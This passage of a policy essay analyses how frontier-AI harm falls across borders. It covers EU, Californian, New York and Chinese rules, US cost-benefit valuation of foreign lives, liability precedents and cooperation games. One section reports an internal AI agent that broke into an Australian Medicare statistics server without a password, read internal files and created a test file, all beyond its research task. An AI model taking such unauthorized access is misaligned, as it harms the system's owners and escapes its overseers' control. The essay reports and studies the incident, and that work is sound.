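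Once a software fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was. Organisations that are slow to update, many of them in poorer countries, may therefore be in more danger for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

Unequal access to good models does the most harm where organizations run their own software. Many banks, payment companies and government agencies have programs of their own, and repairs to Linux don't fix those. To find the flaws in such a program, its owner needs direct access to a good model or has to trust somebody else with the code.

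Cheap open models narrow that gap. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, and neither the US government nor Anthropic could have switched it off. A power company in Nigeria can run such a model on its own code without anyone's permission. But criminals can use the same model against the company, and they need only one flaw that its engineers have missed. Open models therefore make access to AI more equal without necessarily making security more equal, because a company needs enough capable staff to act on what the model finds.

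The host also remains exposed to other countries' weak defences. Attackers often break into poorly protected computers and use them to attack better targets, which hides where the attack came from. An article on CircleID about AI governance in Africa argues that a state unable to detect attacks is a risk to the whole system, and that foreign partners should treat technical help as a shared obligation instead of aid. NotPetya reached large American companies through their branches in Ukraine. If 40% of America's losses in a future attack came through foreign suppliers and offices, perfect defences at home would not prevent that 40%.

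That gives the United States a selfish reason to share its defences, but not to share them equally. German car-parts makers and Japanese banks are closely connected to American companies, so protecting them protects Americans. A district hospital in Malawi has few such connections. Criminals might use its computers to attack Americans, but American companies can block traffic from the hospital much more cheaply than anyone can repair its network.

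## Do national laws and cost-benefit rules count harm abroad?

A host government's laws could require developers to protect a hospital in Malawi even if the government has no selfish reason to protect it. Under the AI laws of California and New York, a death in Malawi counts towards the threshold for catastrophe just as a death in Los Angeles does. The European Union's law deals mostly with Europe, and the guidance that American federal agencies use to judge new regulations leaves foreign deaths out of the main total of costs and benefits. None of these rules gives foreign victims a right to compensation.

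### Europe's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online text, defines this as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from harm to public health, safety or society as a whole, and the definition doesn't specify whose health or which society.

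A pandemic that began in Brazil would almost certainly qualify because it would disrupt European trade and travel within weeks, but a wave of attacks on African power companies might not qualify.

The Act's statement of purpose is ambiguous too. In the copy published by AGORA, a database of AI laws, Article 1 refers to protection "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". "In the Union" could describe where the systems are or where the harm occurs. If it describes the systems, harm in Kenya from a model on sale in Europe is covered. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", which supports the reading that only harm within the Union counts.

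The definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It includes a person's death and serious harm to property, with no mention of place. So a company might have to report deaths outside Europe even if the risk of those deaths wouldn't have counted as systemic.

The wording may not matter much for prevention, because companies rarely train a separate model for Europe. A safeguard that stops a model from helping Europeans make pathogens usually protects everybody. The Act's larger gap is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

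The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The Commission has limited staff, so it will probably investigate harm to Europeans first, regardless of how a court might read the definition.

### California and New York

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) doesn't limit where the victims or property can be. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

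All deaths count equally toward the law's death threshold, which is unusual. The damage threshold is harder to reach in a poor country, because the same number of ruined homes is worth less money there. Falls in share prices don't count toward it. The law also excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, so if the military lawfully used a frontier model and killed foreign civilians, their deaths wouldn't count.

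New York's law uses the same thresholds. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes this to a compromise that copied much of the Californian text, after the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. The geographic limit in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to the model rather than the harm. The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

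A court might still decide that these legislatures meant to protect only people at home. That seems unlikely, because both laws regulate what companies do inside the state, and counting a foreign victim wouldn't extend either law to actions taken abroad.

Enforcement is much weaker than the definitions suggest. Developers have to publish documents, report incidents, tell the truth about risks and follow their own safety frameworks. If they don't, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Neither law lets victims sue for these violations. A New York regulator can also act against developers that don't file a disclosure statement, give false information in it or don't pay their share of the regulator's costs. Even if a company contributed to a million deaths, it would owe nothing under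 either law if it had met all of these requirements.

Foreign governments might not hear about an incident. California's law lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention other countries. New York's lets officials share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. Both laws also require a company to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority could presumably be a foreign police force.

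### Chinese rules

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. They would therefore not cover a Chinese company that sold a model only abroad.

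China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and updated in 2025, pays more attention to harm abroad. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and endanger world peace. But the framework has less legal force, because it is guidance and carries no penalties.

### What American agencies count

US federal agencies usually have to estimate the costs and benefits of expensive regulations they propose, following Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. Under the 2003 version, agencies should focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" and report any foreign effects separately.

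A rule might prevent a pandemic that would kill 50 million people, with Americans dying at a quarter of the global average rate. The agency would count about 520,000 deaths in its main total and mention the other 49.5 million elsewhere in the analysis. Officials could still take the deaths abroad into account, but not in the figure that decides whether the rule passes its cost-benefit test.

The Biden administration's version, from November 2023, let agencies include foreign effects in the main total in some circumstances, such as when harm abroad was a useful guide to harm that would eventually reach Americans, or when counting global harm might persuade other countries to do the same. These are mostly arguments about American interests, so even this version didn't treat a foreign death as equal to an American one by default.

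On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 version and bring back the 2003 one. A federal rule on frontier AI would therefore start from harm to Americans, unless Congress required otherwise.

### The social cost of carbon

In climate policy, for example, the social cost of carbon is the estimated damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Each tonne causes damage around the world, so the estimate depends heavily on whether an agency counts losses in other countries.

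| Estimate for emissions in 2020 | Whose damage | Discount rate | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obama administration** | World | 3% | About $50 |
| **First Trump administration** | United States | 3% | About $7 |
| **First Trump administration** | United States | 7% | About $1 |
| **Environmental Protection Agency, 2023** | World | 2% | About $190 |

The first two estimates come from the same models and use the same discount rate, so the sevenfold difference between them comes from whether they count harm abroad. Suppose a regulation costs $2 billion and prevents 100 million tonnes of emissions. Its benefits are worth $5 billion using the global figure, well above its cost, but only $0.7 billion using the domestic one, so it would fail a cost-benefit test.

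Discounting future losses more heavily lowers the figure from $7 to $1. Discounting matters less for a pandemic next year than for warming a century from now. The earlier figure of $50 already counted harm worldwide, so the rise to $190 came from newer models and a lower discount rate.

The domestic figure implies that Americans suffer about 14% of the damage, over three times their share of the world's population. That is mainly because the models measure damage in money. The estimate is also shaky. The National Academies warned in 2017 that the models weren't built to calculate losses for one country, partly because they leave out many of the ways that harm in one region affects another. Estimates of AI disasters would have the same problem, because their harm could also cross borders, as NotPetya did when it spread from Ukraine to Merck.

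US courts haven't settled whether agencies should count harm abroad. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed the Department of Energy to use a global estimate of climate damage in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California rejected an estimate of methane's damage that counted only domestic harm, partly because it ignored Americans living abroad and the foreign property of American companies. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it, which left even domestic damage out of most analyses.

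### A global total can still discount foreign lives

Counting foreign deaths doesn't settle how much each one is worth. Analysts often start with the American value of a statistical life and adjust it for income:

*value abroad = American value × (foreign income ÷ American income)^e*

The exponent *e* is the income elasticity, which measures how quickly the amount people will pay for safety rises with their income. The average American income is about 40 times the average African one. If the American value is $10 million and *e* is 1, the African value is $250,000. If *e* is 1.5, which some economists consider more realistic for very poor countries, the African value is about $40,000.

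Adjusting the value of lives for income has caused a public row before. A 1995 report by the UN's climate panel included estimates that valued lives at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones. Campaigners and several governments objected that the countries causing most of the warming were using their own wealth to make the damage look smaller. The Environmental Protection Agency's global figure of $190 also adjusts the value of lives for income. Yet American agencies use a single value for everyone inside the United States, regardless of income.

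Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack hits a rich host country and a poor country with a fortieth of its income.

| | Host country | Poor country | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 20,000 | 1 million | 2% |
| **Economic damage** | $300 billion | $50 billion | 86% |
| **Total, lives valued by income** | $500 billion | $300 billion | 63% |
| **Total, every life valued at $10 million** | $500 billion | $10 trillion | 5% |

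If lives are valued by income, the host country appears to be the main victim, even though 98% of the dead lived elsewhere.

Suppose a safeguard costing $100 billion would remove a 10% chance of this attack. It is worth $50 billion if the host counts only its own losses, and $80 billion if it counts both countries' losses but values lives by income. It fails the cost-benefit test either way. If the host values all lives equally, the safeguard is worth over $1 trillion. In this example, counting foreigners raises the benefit by 60%, and then valuing their lives equally raises it another 13-fold.

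There is a good argument for using lower values of life in poor countries when the people at risk pay for their own protection. A rule that values each life at $10 million could force a Malawian family to spend money it needs for food on reducing a tiny risk. In this example, however, a foreign company creates the risk and could pay for the safeguard, so how much the victims could have afforded isn't very relevant.

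Valuing every life equally doesn't help much if the value is low. If every life were valued at $250,000, the host's share of the harm would be about 50%, because the economic damage would outweigh most of the deaths.

### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

The best recent test of what a harmed country can do is a breach in Australia that caused very little damage. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts released to parliament.

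OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it found a way to make the Medicare server follow its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

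OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, first saw the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

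Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for up to 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia, and the news took another nine days to reach the top of the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by almost four weeks, but it would not have affected the time before discovery, which was the longest part of the delay.

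California's law was already in force, but it probably didn't require a report. The law covers unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Deceiving the developer to evade its controls can also make an incident reportable, but the released documents don't describe any such deception. The breach would be hard to call a serious incident under the EU's definition, even if it had happened in Europe.

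Australia's response was mostly political. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. His government also ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November.

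One of the review's recommendations is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another part of it led the government to look at a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Offences like this usually punish a company for taking too few precautions, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone intended the crime. Such an offence would be useful here, because OpenAI says the breach was unintentional and an AI agent can't stand trial.

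These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. According to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), the government also intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and to set up an AI safety regulator.

Australia had advantages that most countries lack. It is a rich American ally, its prime minister can get Altman's attention, and AI companies want to build data centres there. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach increased scrutiny of those data centres. Even so, Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. A country with fewer customers and weaker cyber defences would have less to bargain with and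 might never learn that it had been breached.

### Suing across borders

A harmed country or its citizens could also go to court. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains why liability law works badly when AI causes harm across borders. Victims have to establish which country's courts should hear the case and which country's law applies, then trace the harm through companies that may have built, adapted and deployed the system in different places. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's isn't.

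The EU proposed a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims, but never adopted it. Tran also warns that relying on private insurance could deepen inequality, because many countries have weak insurance markets and courts.

The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India shows how hard it can be to hold a foreign parent company liable. The leak killed thousands of people near a pesticide plant whose majority owner was the American company Union Carbide. India sued in New York, but in 1986 the judge sent the case to the Indian courts. India claimed about $3 billion there, and Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million.

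Governments can make claims against each other too. In the 1930s, fumes from a private smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland in Washington State. Canada accepted responsibility and paid about $430,000, and an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The ruling is an encouraging precedent for countries harmed by a foreign AI company, but Canada had agreed to arbitration. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a country harmed by an American or Chinese developer would usually need that developer's government to consent before it could bring a case.

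### Nuclear accidents and falling satellites

Treaties on nuclear accidents avoid some of these problems. Under the main conventions, the operator of a reactor must carry insurance and pay for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. In exchange, countries can cap the operator's liability, and victims usually have to sue in the country where the accident happened.

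These treaties didn't help the foreign victims of Chernobyl. The Soviet Union hadn't joined any of them when the reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing for the fallout abroad. Several governments considered claims but never pursued them. Instead, West Germany compensated its farmers, Sweden paid its reindeer herders, and Britain paid sheep farmers under restrictions that weren't fully lifted until 2012. More than 40 countries later helped pay for a new shelter over the ruined reactor.

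A newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, reserves half of its international fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened. The United States has joined, but China hasn't. The treaty is designed for much smaller disasters than the ones discussed here. Under it, the country with the reactor guarantees about $400 million before the international fund contributes. If an AI-enabled disaster killed a million people, that guarantee would come to $400 per death.

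The treaty on damage from space objects is more generous to victims. Since 1972 it has made the launching state liable for damage on the ground, with no cap and no need to prove fault, even if a private company owned the object. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, claimed C$6 million and received C$3 million.

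A similar rule for AI could change a host government's incentives even if the government paid for only a small part of the harm. In a disaster where Americans suffered a quarter of the average loss, the world's loss would be 96 times the American loss. If the United States expected to compensate foreigners for 10% of their losses, that ratio would fall to about 9.

But satellites are easier to trace than AI systems. Canada knew whose satellite had crashed, whereas a country hit by an AI-designed pathogen might never learn which model had helped make it. The space powers also risked less by accepting liability, because falling debris rarely hits anything valuable, while AI developers and their governments could face claims large enough to bankrupt them.

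The largest claims would be impossible to pay. The $500 trillion of harm in the earlier pandemic example is about 16 times the yearly output of the United States. Tran notes that governments often back private insurers in the nuclear industry, but no government could do so for a loss of this size. A liability treaty would therefore have to collect money from developers before a disaster, for example through compulsory insurance that cost more for riskier models. Insurers have very little experience to help them set the price.

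## Does uneven harm make international cooperation harder or easier?

Almost any serious agreement on AI, including a liability treaty, would need the consent of the United States and China. Uneven harm makes their consent harder to win when the harm spares those two countries, because other countries can't slow down an American or Chinese developer themselves. It can make cooperation easier when a badly exposed country can act alone or offer the developer's host country something in return, but few of the most exposed countries can do either.

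### When everyone would lose everything

Countries often do too little about shared dangers because each can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that the threat of catastrophe can remove this temptation. Suppose disaster strikes if countries' combined efforts fall below a threshold, everybody knows the threshold, and the disaster would harm each country far more than doing its share would. A country that cheats then brings the disaster on itself. A treaty only has to settle who does what, because fear of the disaster keeps countries from cheating.

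For example, suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. Restraint lowers a country's payoff by 20. Unless both countries restrain their developers, a disaster lowers each country's payoff by 100. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | −20, −20 | −120, −100 |
| **A goes ahead** | −100, −120 | −100, −100 |

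If A expects B to show restraint, A should do the same, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. If A expects B to go ahead, A's restraint would be wasted. Both countries prefer the top left cell, where both show restraint, and neither gains by leaving it, so they mainly need to reassure each other.

Now suppose the disaster would cost A only 10.

| | B restrains | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
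| **A restrains** | −20, −20 | −30, −100 |
| **A goes ahead** | −10, −120 | −10, −100 |

A now does better by going ahead, whatever B does. B can see this, so it doesn't hold back either, and together they lose 110 instead of 40.

Cooperation fails here because A would lose less from the disaster than from restraint. If A stood to lose 30 from the disaster, it would restrain itself alongside B, even though B would lose more than three times as much. Harm can therefore be quite uneven without undermining an agreement, as long as the sheltered country would still lose more from the disaster than from restraint.

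A treaty can sometimes keep a country that would lose less from a catastrophe on board by requiring less of it. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 identical countries must together cut emissions by 600 units, or 30 each, and the treaty holds if each country would lose at least 420.5 in the catastrophe. Suppose one country would lose only 250 and the others 500. By the formula that gives the 420.5 threshold, the less exposed country would refuse to cut 30 units but would agree to cut 23, and the others could make up the difference by cutting about 30.4 each.

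It is much harder for countries to compensate for each other's inaction on AI than on climate change. If one country cuts its emissions less, another can cut more, but Kenya can't make up for an American company that trains a dangerous model. The country that hosts the developer has to do most of the restraining itself.

Barrett's argument also fails if nobody knows where the threshold is. Doing slightly less then makes disaster only slightly more likely, so each country is tempted to do slightly less. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in the laboratory and found that an uncertain threshold brings back the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating although all would be better off if nobody did. For AI, nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe, or which safeguards would be enough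 to prevent one. An AI treaty would therefore probably need outside enforcement even if the harm fell equally on every country, so uneven harm would weaken cooperation less than the two tables suggest.

Having only two host countries makes cooperation easier. In Barrett's model, two or three identical countries can cooperate fully even without the threat of a catastrophe. But they would be cooperating for their own benefit. If the United States and China each had a relative exposure, r, of 0.25, together they would suffer only about 5% of the harm, so they could sign a stable treaty that suited them both but left everyone else with far too much risk.

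### When one country has enough at stake to act alone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson pointed out that a group can get a shared benefit without an agreement if one member gains enough to pay the whole cost. He called such a group "privileged". Uneven harm can make a group of countries privileged by concentrating the losses on one of them.

For example, the payments attack that Lloyd's modelled would cost the world $3.5 trillion, including $1.1 trillion for the United States. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 billion and removes a 10% chance of the attack. The safeguard is worth $110 billion to the United States, which would buy it even if nobody else contributed. If the same losses were spread evenly over the world's people, the American benefit would be only about $14 billion, and the United States would wait for others to help.

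This works because the exposed country also hosts AI developers. If India or Ukraine bore a third of the losses instead, it would have just as strong a reason to act but no authority over the developers.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply Olson's idea to AI. They think a great power might set safety standards for its own reasons and thereby benefit everyone. They also warn that great powers acting separately may make each other race faster, which would cancel some of the benefit. An American safety programme that also produces more capable models could easily push China to race faster.

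One country's effort can also encourage others. *Environmental catastrophes and mitigation policies in a multiregion world* (Besley and Dixit, 2018) models climate disasters whose likelihood and cost differ between regions. It finds that a region will pay more for prevention if other regions are contributing too, which fits the conditional promises governments make at climate talks. An exposed country that acts first might therefore lead a sheltered one to contribute more. But in the model a region's reason to pay is its own expected losses, so a region that would lose almost nothing has little reason to respond.

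### Paying the sheltered country to stop

In economics, a side payment is a payment from a country that gains from an agreement to one that would otherwise lose by it. In the second table above, B could promise A 30 in return for restraint. A would then gain 10 instead of losing 10, and B would lose 50 instead of 100. Any payment between 10 and 80 would leave both better off.

In an earlier paper, *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Barrett showed that side payments can greatly increase participation in a treaty when countries are very unequal, because those with the most to gain can pay the others to join. Identical countries have little reason to pay each other. Inequality can therefore make an agreement more valuable when payments are allowed.

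Countries with uneven stakes in a problem have cooperated before by compensating those that gave something up. By the early twentieth century, hunters from Japan and Canada were killing so many fur seals at sea that the herds on American and Russian islands were collapsing. Under a 1911 treaty, Japan and Canada stopped hunting seals at sea in return for a share of the skins that the Americans and Russians took on land, and the herds recovered.

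An AI deal would be far more expensive. In the earlier example of an American AI project, suppose the risk of the pandemic is 5% and the American r is 0.25. The United States would then gain about $1.7 trillion from going ahead, net of its expected losses, so it would want at least that much to stop. The rest of the world would gain about $23 trillion if the project stopped, which seems to leave plenty of room for a bargain.

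But most of that $23 trillion is the value of lives, at $10 million each, which nobody can spend. The $1.7 trillion would have to be paid in actual money, and it is close to sub-Saharan Africa's annual output. Some of the countries that would benefit most from a deal therefore couldn't afford it. Rich countries such as Germany and Japan could contribute, but they may be sheltered too.

Paying countries to cancel dangerous projects also gives them a reason to start such projects. A host country that received $1.7 trillion for cancelling one might announce another. Compliance would also be harder to check than under the fur seal treaty, where everyone could count the skins and see the ships, because a company can train a model in secret.

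### What exposed countries can offer or withhold

Countries without the money could bargain with other things, most obviously access to their markets. A government can refuse to let a company sell a model unless the company meets conditions, and the threat is credible if the market is large. But a ban would deprive the country's own people of the model, and it wouldn't affect systems that a company uses only internally. The European Union has tried hardest to use its market in this way. Chatham House argues that the EU's AI rules have not yet spread to other countries as European rules on other products have.

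A few countries have more power because they supply chip-making equipment and materials. Developers depend on ASML's lithography machines, memory chips mostly from South Korea, and specialised chemicals mostly from Japan. Withholding these would take a while to hurt developers, because existing data centres would keep running. The United States could also retaliate by withholding the American parts used in ASML's most advanced machines.

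Sites for data centres give countries less bargaining power. Companies want land, electricity and quick permits, which Gulf states and Australia can offer, but a company refused by one country can usually build in another.

Exposed countries could easily offer to recognize other countries' rules. If Brazil, India and Indonesia agreed to accept safety tests done in the United States, developers could sell in all three without repeating the tests. In exchange, the three governments could ask that the tests cover their languages, in which safeguards tend to be weaker, and that developers report incidents to them as well as to the US government.

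Few countries are both badly exposed and powerful. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have valuable technology, but the countries likely to suffer most in a pandemic like that of 1918 are in Africa and South Asia. Malawi, for example, has little that AI developers need. India is the main exception, because it would probably lose the most lives in such a pandemic and AI companies badly want its market.

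Countries with bargaining power may also use it for goals other than safety. Chatham House finds that middle powers' worries about access to frontier AI have made them less interested in strict rules. It describes the US-led Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chip supply chains, as an exchange of economic benefits without a broader common purpose. If the Dutch trade their cooperation on lithography machines for guaranteed access to American models, they have less leverage left to demand safety.

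### What happens in the laboratory

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues created a game, the collective-risk social dilemma, to study this kind of problem. Six players, who can't talk to each other, get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, each player will probably lose the rest.

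When the chance of losing was 90%, 5 of 10 groups succeeded. When it was 50%, only one did, and when it was 10%, none did. Giving nothing was rational at 10%, since a player who did so would keep €36 on average, while one who contributed a fair share would keep €20. A sheltered country is in roughly the same position, except that all six players in the game were sheltered.

Later experiments made the players unequal. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) summarise several in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*. The table shows how many groups reached the target when only wealth differed.

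| | Equal players | Unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| **Tavoni and colleagues, 2011** | 50% | 20% |
| **Burton-Chellew, May and West, 2013** | 87% | 62% |
| **Brown and Kroll, 2017** | 60% | 70% |

These results don't agree, and some of the differences may be due to chance. Tavoni and colleagues split 240 players into groups of six, with ten groups playing each of four versions of the game. If inequality had no effect, a gap as large as 5 successes against 2 would still occur about a third of the time.

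Communication seems to matter more. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni and colleagues report that groups succeeded far more often when players could announce what they intended to give. In successful groups, wealth tended to even out during the game, and rich players signalled early that they would give more. This is the closest the experiments come to testing side payments, although the rich players gave to the shared account, not directly to the poor players.

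Burton-Chellew, May and West also varied the risk. When the rich players were less likely than the poor ones to suffer from a disaster, they gave a smaller share of their money, and cooperation collapsed. Groups did considerably better when the rich players faced the higher risk. If states behave similarly, the most dangerous case is a host that is rich and sheltered, as the United States would be in a repeat of the 1918 flu. States should find it easier to cooperate on a disaster that threatens American wealth, like the payments attack.

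Waichman and colleagues, by contrast, found that groups with unequal losses succeeded significantly more often than groups with equal losses. Their experiment also used groups of six with a €120 target, but a group that missed the target faced a two-thirds chance of a disaster in which each player would lose part of their remaining money. In equal groups, every player would lose 75%. In unequal groups, three players would lose 60% and three would lose 90%. When the players facing the smaller loss were also richer, the success rate was not significantly different from that of equal groups.

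The sheltered players in the unequal groups were surprisingly generous. A player facing a 60% loss would keep €24 on average by giving nothing and letting the group fail, but only €20 by paying an equal share. Yet in most of the successful groups with unequal losses, everyone paid about the same. Some sheltered players may have preferred a certain €20, but a sense of fairness probably influenced them too.

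Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues found similar generosity in *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*. They put people in groups of four, where two members faced a 50% risk of losing their money if the group failed and two faced a 90% risk. Both pairs gave about the same amount. But 76% of groups succeeded when a lottery had decided who got the lower risk, compared with 40% when players had earned it by doing well in a task. A government that credits good management for its vaccines and hospitals might therefore feel less obliged to help than one that thinks it was lucky.

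The evidence on whether unequal risk by itself helps or hurts cooperation is mixed. Malthouse and colleagues cite two other experiments. In one, groups succeeded equally often whether or not their members were equally vulnerable, and in the other, unequal partners found it harder to reach an agreement.

A real disaster could be more unequal than any of these experiments. The sheltered players had an r of 0.8 in Waichman and colleagues' game and about 0.7 in Malthouse and colleagues', while r for the United States might be 0.1 in a repeat of the 1918 flu. People who will give up €4 to be fair might not give up €12.

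Small-stakes games can show that people don't act strictly out of self-interest and that talking helps them cooperate, but they are worse at predicting what states will do. A student spending her own €40 doesn't have to justify her choice to anyone, while a president who gives up a trillion-dollar industry must explain it to voters and shareholders. Other research suggests that groups usually make more self-interested decisions than individuals do. The games also let every player help prevent the disaster, whereas most countries can do little to prevent an AI disaster and would be harmed if two other countries failed to cooperate.

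The players in these games also had no way to protect only themselves. A newer experiment gave players that option. It had more than 7,500 participants in 34 countries, again in groups of four. According to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Wealthy protect themselves from climate risks* (2026), rich players were more likely to pay for protection that covered only themselves, which left poor players vulnerable. Host governments have a similar choice between prevention and self-protection.

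### Would a distant disaster work as a warning?

Many people expect that a limited AI disaster would frighten governments into cooperating. Chatham House thinks serious AI governance may come only after a crisis, once inaction hurts politicians more than acting would. If the victims are mostly abroad, though, inaction may do politicians in the host countries very little damage.

In *The Suicide Region* (2025), Tan argues that such a disaster would not slow the race, no matter where it struck. He uses the same two-rival model as before. Suppose winning is worth 100, deploying costs 5, and there is an 80% chance that the system is safe. If it isn't, each rival loses 200. The one that deploys first can expect to gain 35 (80 − 40 − 5), and the one that waits can expect to lose 40.

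Now suppose a disaster convinces both rivals that each would lose 1,000 in a failure. The first to deploy can expect to lose 125, while the one that waits can expect to lose 200. Deploying is still better by 75, as before, even though it has become a very bad bet. Tan calls this situation the suicide region.

A warning could even speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose each thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and the other's only 60%. Each then believes that deploying first would lower the chance of ruin by 20 percentage points. If the warning raises each side's estimate of the loss from ruin from 200 to 1,000 units, the expected benefit of that reduction rises from 40 to 200.

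Tan again assumes that the rival will certainly deploy and that the winner takes everything, and his model includes no other countries. If the two rivals shared the prize equally, the race in his model would disappear. He accepts that a severe enough disaster might lead governments to share the prize or make developers liable, and that this would work.

If we relax the first assumption, the location of the disaster matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival will hold back if a government does. With the other numbers unchanged, holding back becomes the government's better choice once its losses from ruin would exceed 750. A disaster at home might raise its estimate of those losses from 200 to 1,000, which would be enough to make it hold back. A disaster abroad might raise the estimate only to 250, so the government would carry on.

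A disaster also provides information about how unsafe the technology is, wherever the victims live. If an American model helps someone release a pathogen in Brazil, its developer learns as much about the failed safeguards as it would from a release in Ohio. This information would slow the race in Tan's model only if it made the rivals very pessimistic about their chance of success. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, deploying first is worthwhile unless that chance is below 5%.

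Past accidents suggest that distant disasters change policy, though not always for the benefit of the people who suffered. After the Bhopal gas leak in 1984, and a much smaller one the following year at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, Congress passed a law that made American chemical plants disclose their hazards and help local officials plan for emergencies. The law probably made Americans safer, but it didn't cover American companies' plants abroad, so it didn't protect the people living near them.

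The Fukushima accident in 2011 is a more hopeful precedent. It killed nobody in Germany, yet within months Germany had shut eight reactors and decided to close the rest. But Germans were already divided over nuclear power, and Germany wasn't racing other countries to build reactors.

Governments also have reasons to care about foreign victims that Tan leaves out, including altruism. Since 2003, the United States has spent more than $100 billion on a programme against HIV, mostly in Africa, which by its own estimate has saved about 25 million lives. That is only around $4,000 per life, and the US government has since cut foreign aid heavily. But even weak altruism can matter if enough foreigners would die. In the pandemic with an American r of 0.25, if the US government gave each foreign life 1% of the weight of an American one, the loss it counted would almost double, and the highest risk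 it would accept would fall from 39% to about 20%. If it gave each foreign life 10% of the weight, the highest acceptable risk would fall to under 4%.

Through trade, the host country bears some of the losses directly, as American companies did with NotPetya. Reputation could matter too, because the two host countries compete for customers. If an American model caused a disaster in Indonesia, other governments might buy Chinese models instead. The threat of losing customers works only if buyers know which model was responsible and trust the alternative more.

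Harmed countries might also retaliate with tariffs, export bans or cyberattacks on data centres. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, so an American or Chinese government would have to take their anger seriously, but most of the poorest countries can't threaten much. Retaliation could backfire, since a country hosting AI projects may hide them or rush to finish them if it fears sabotage.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

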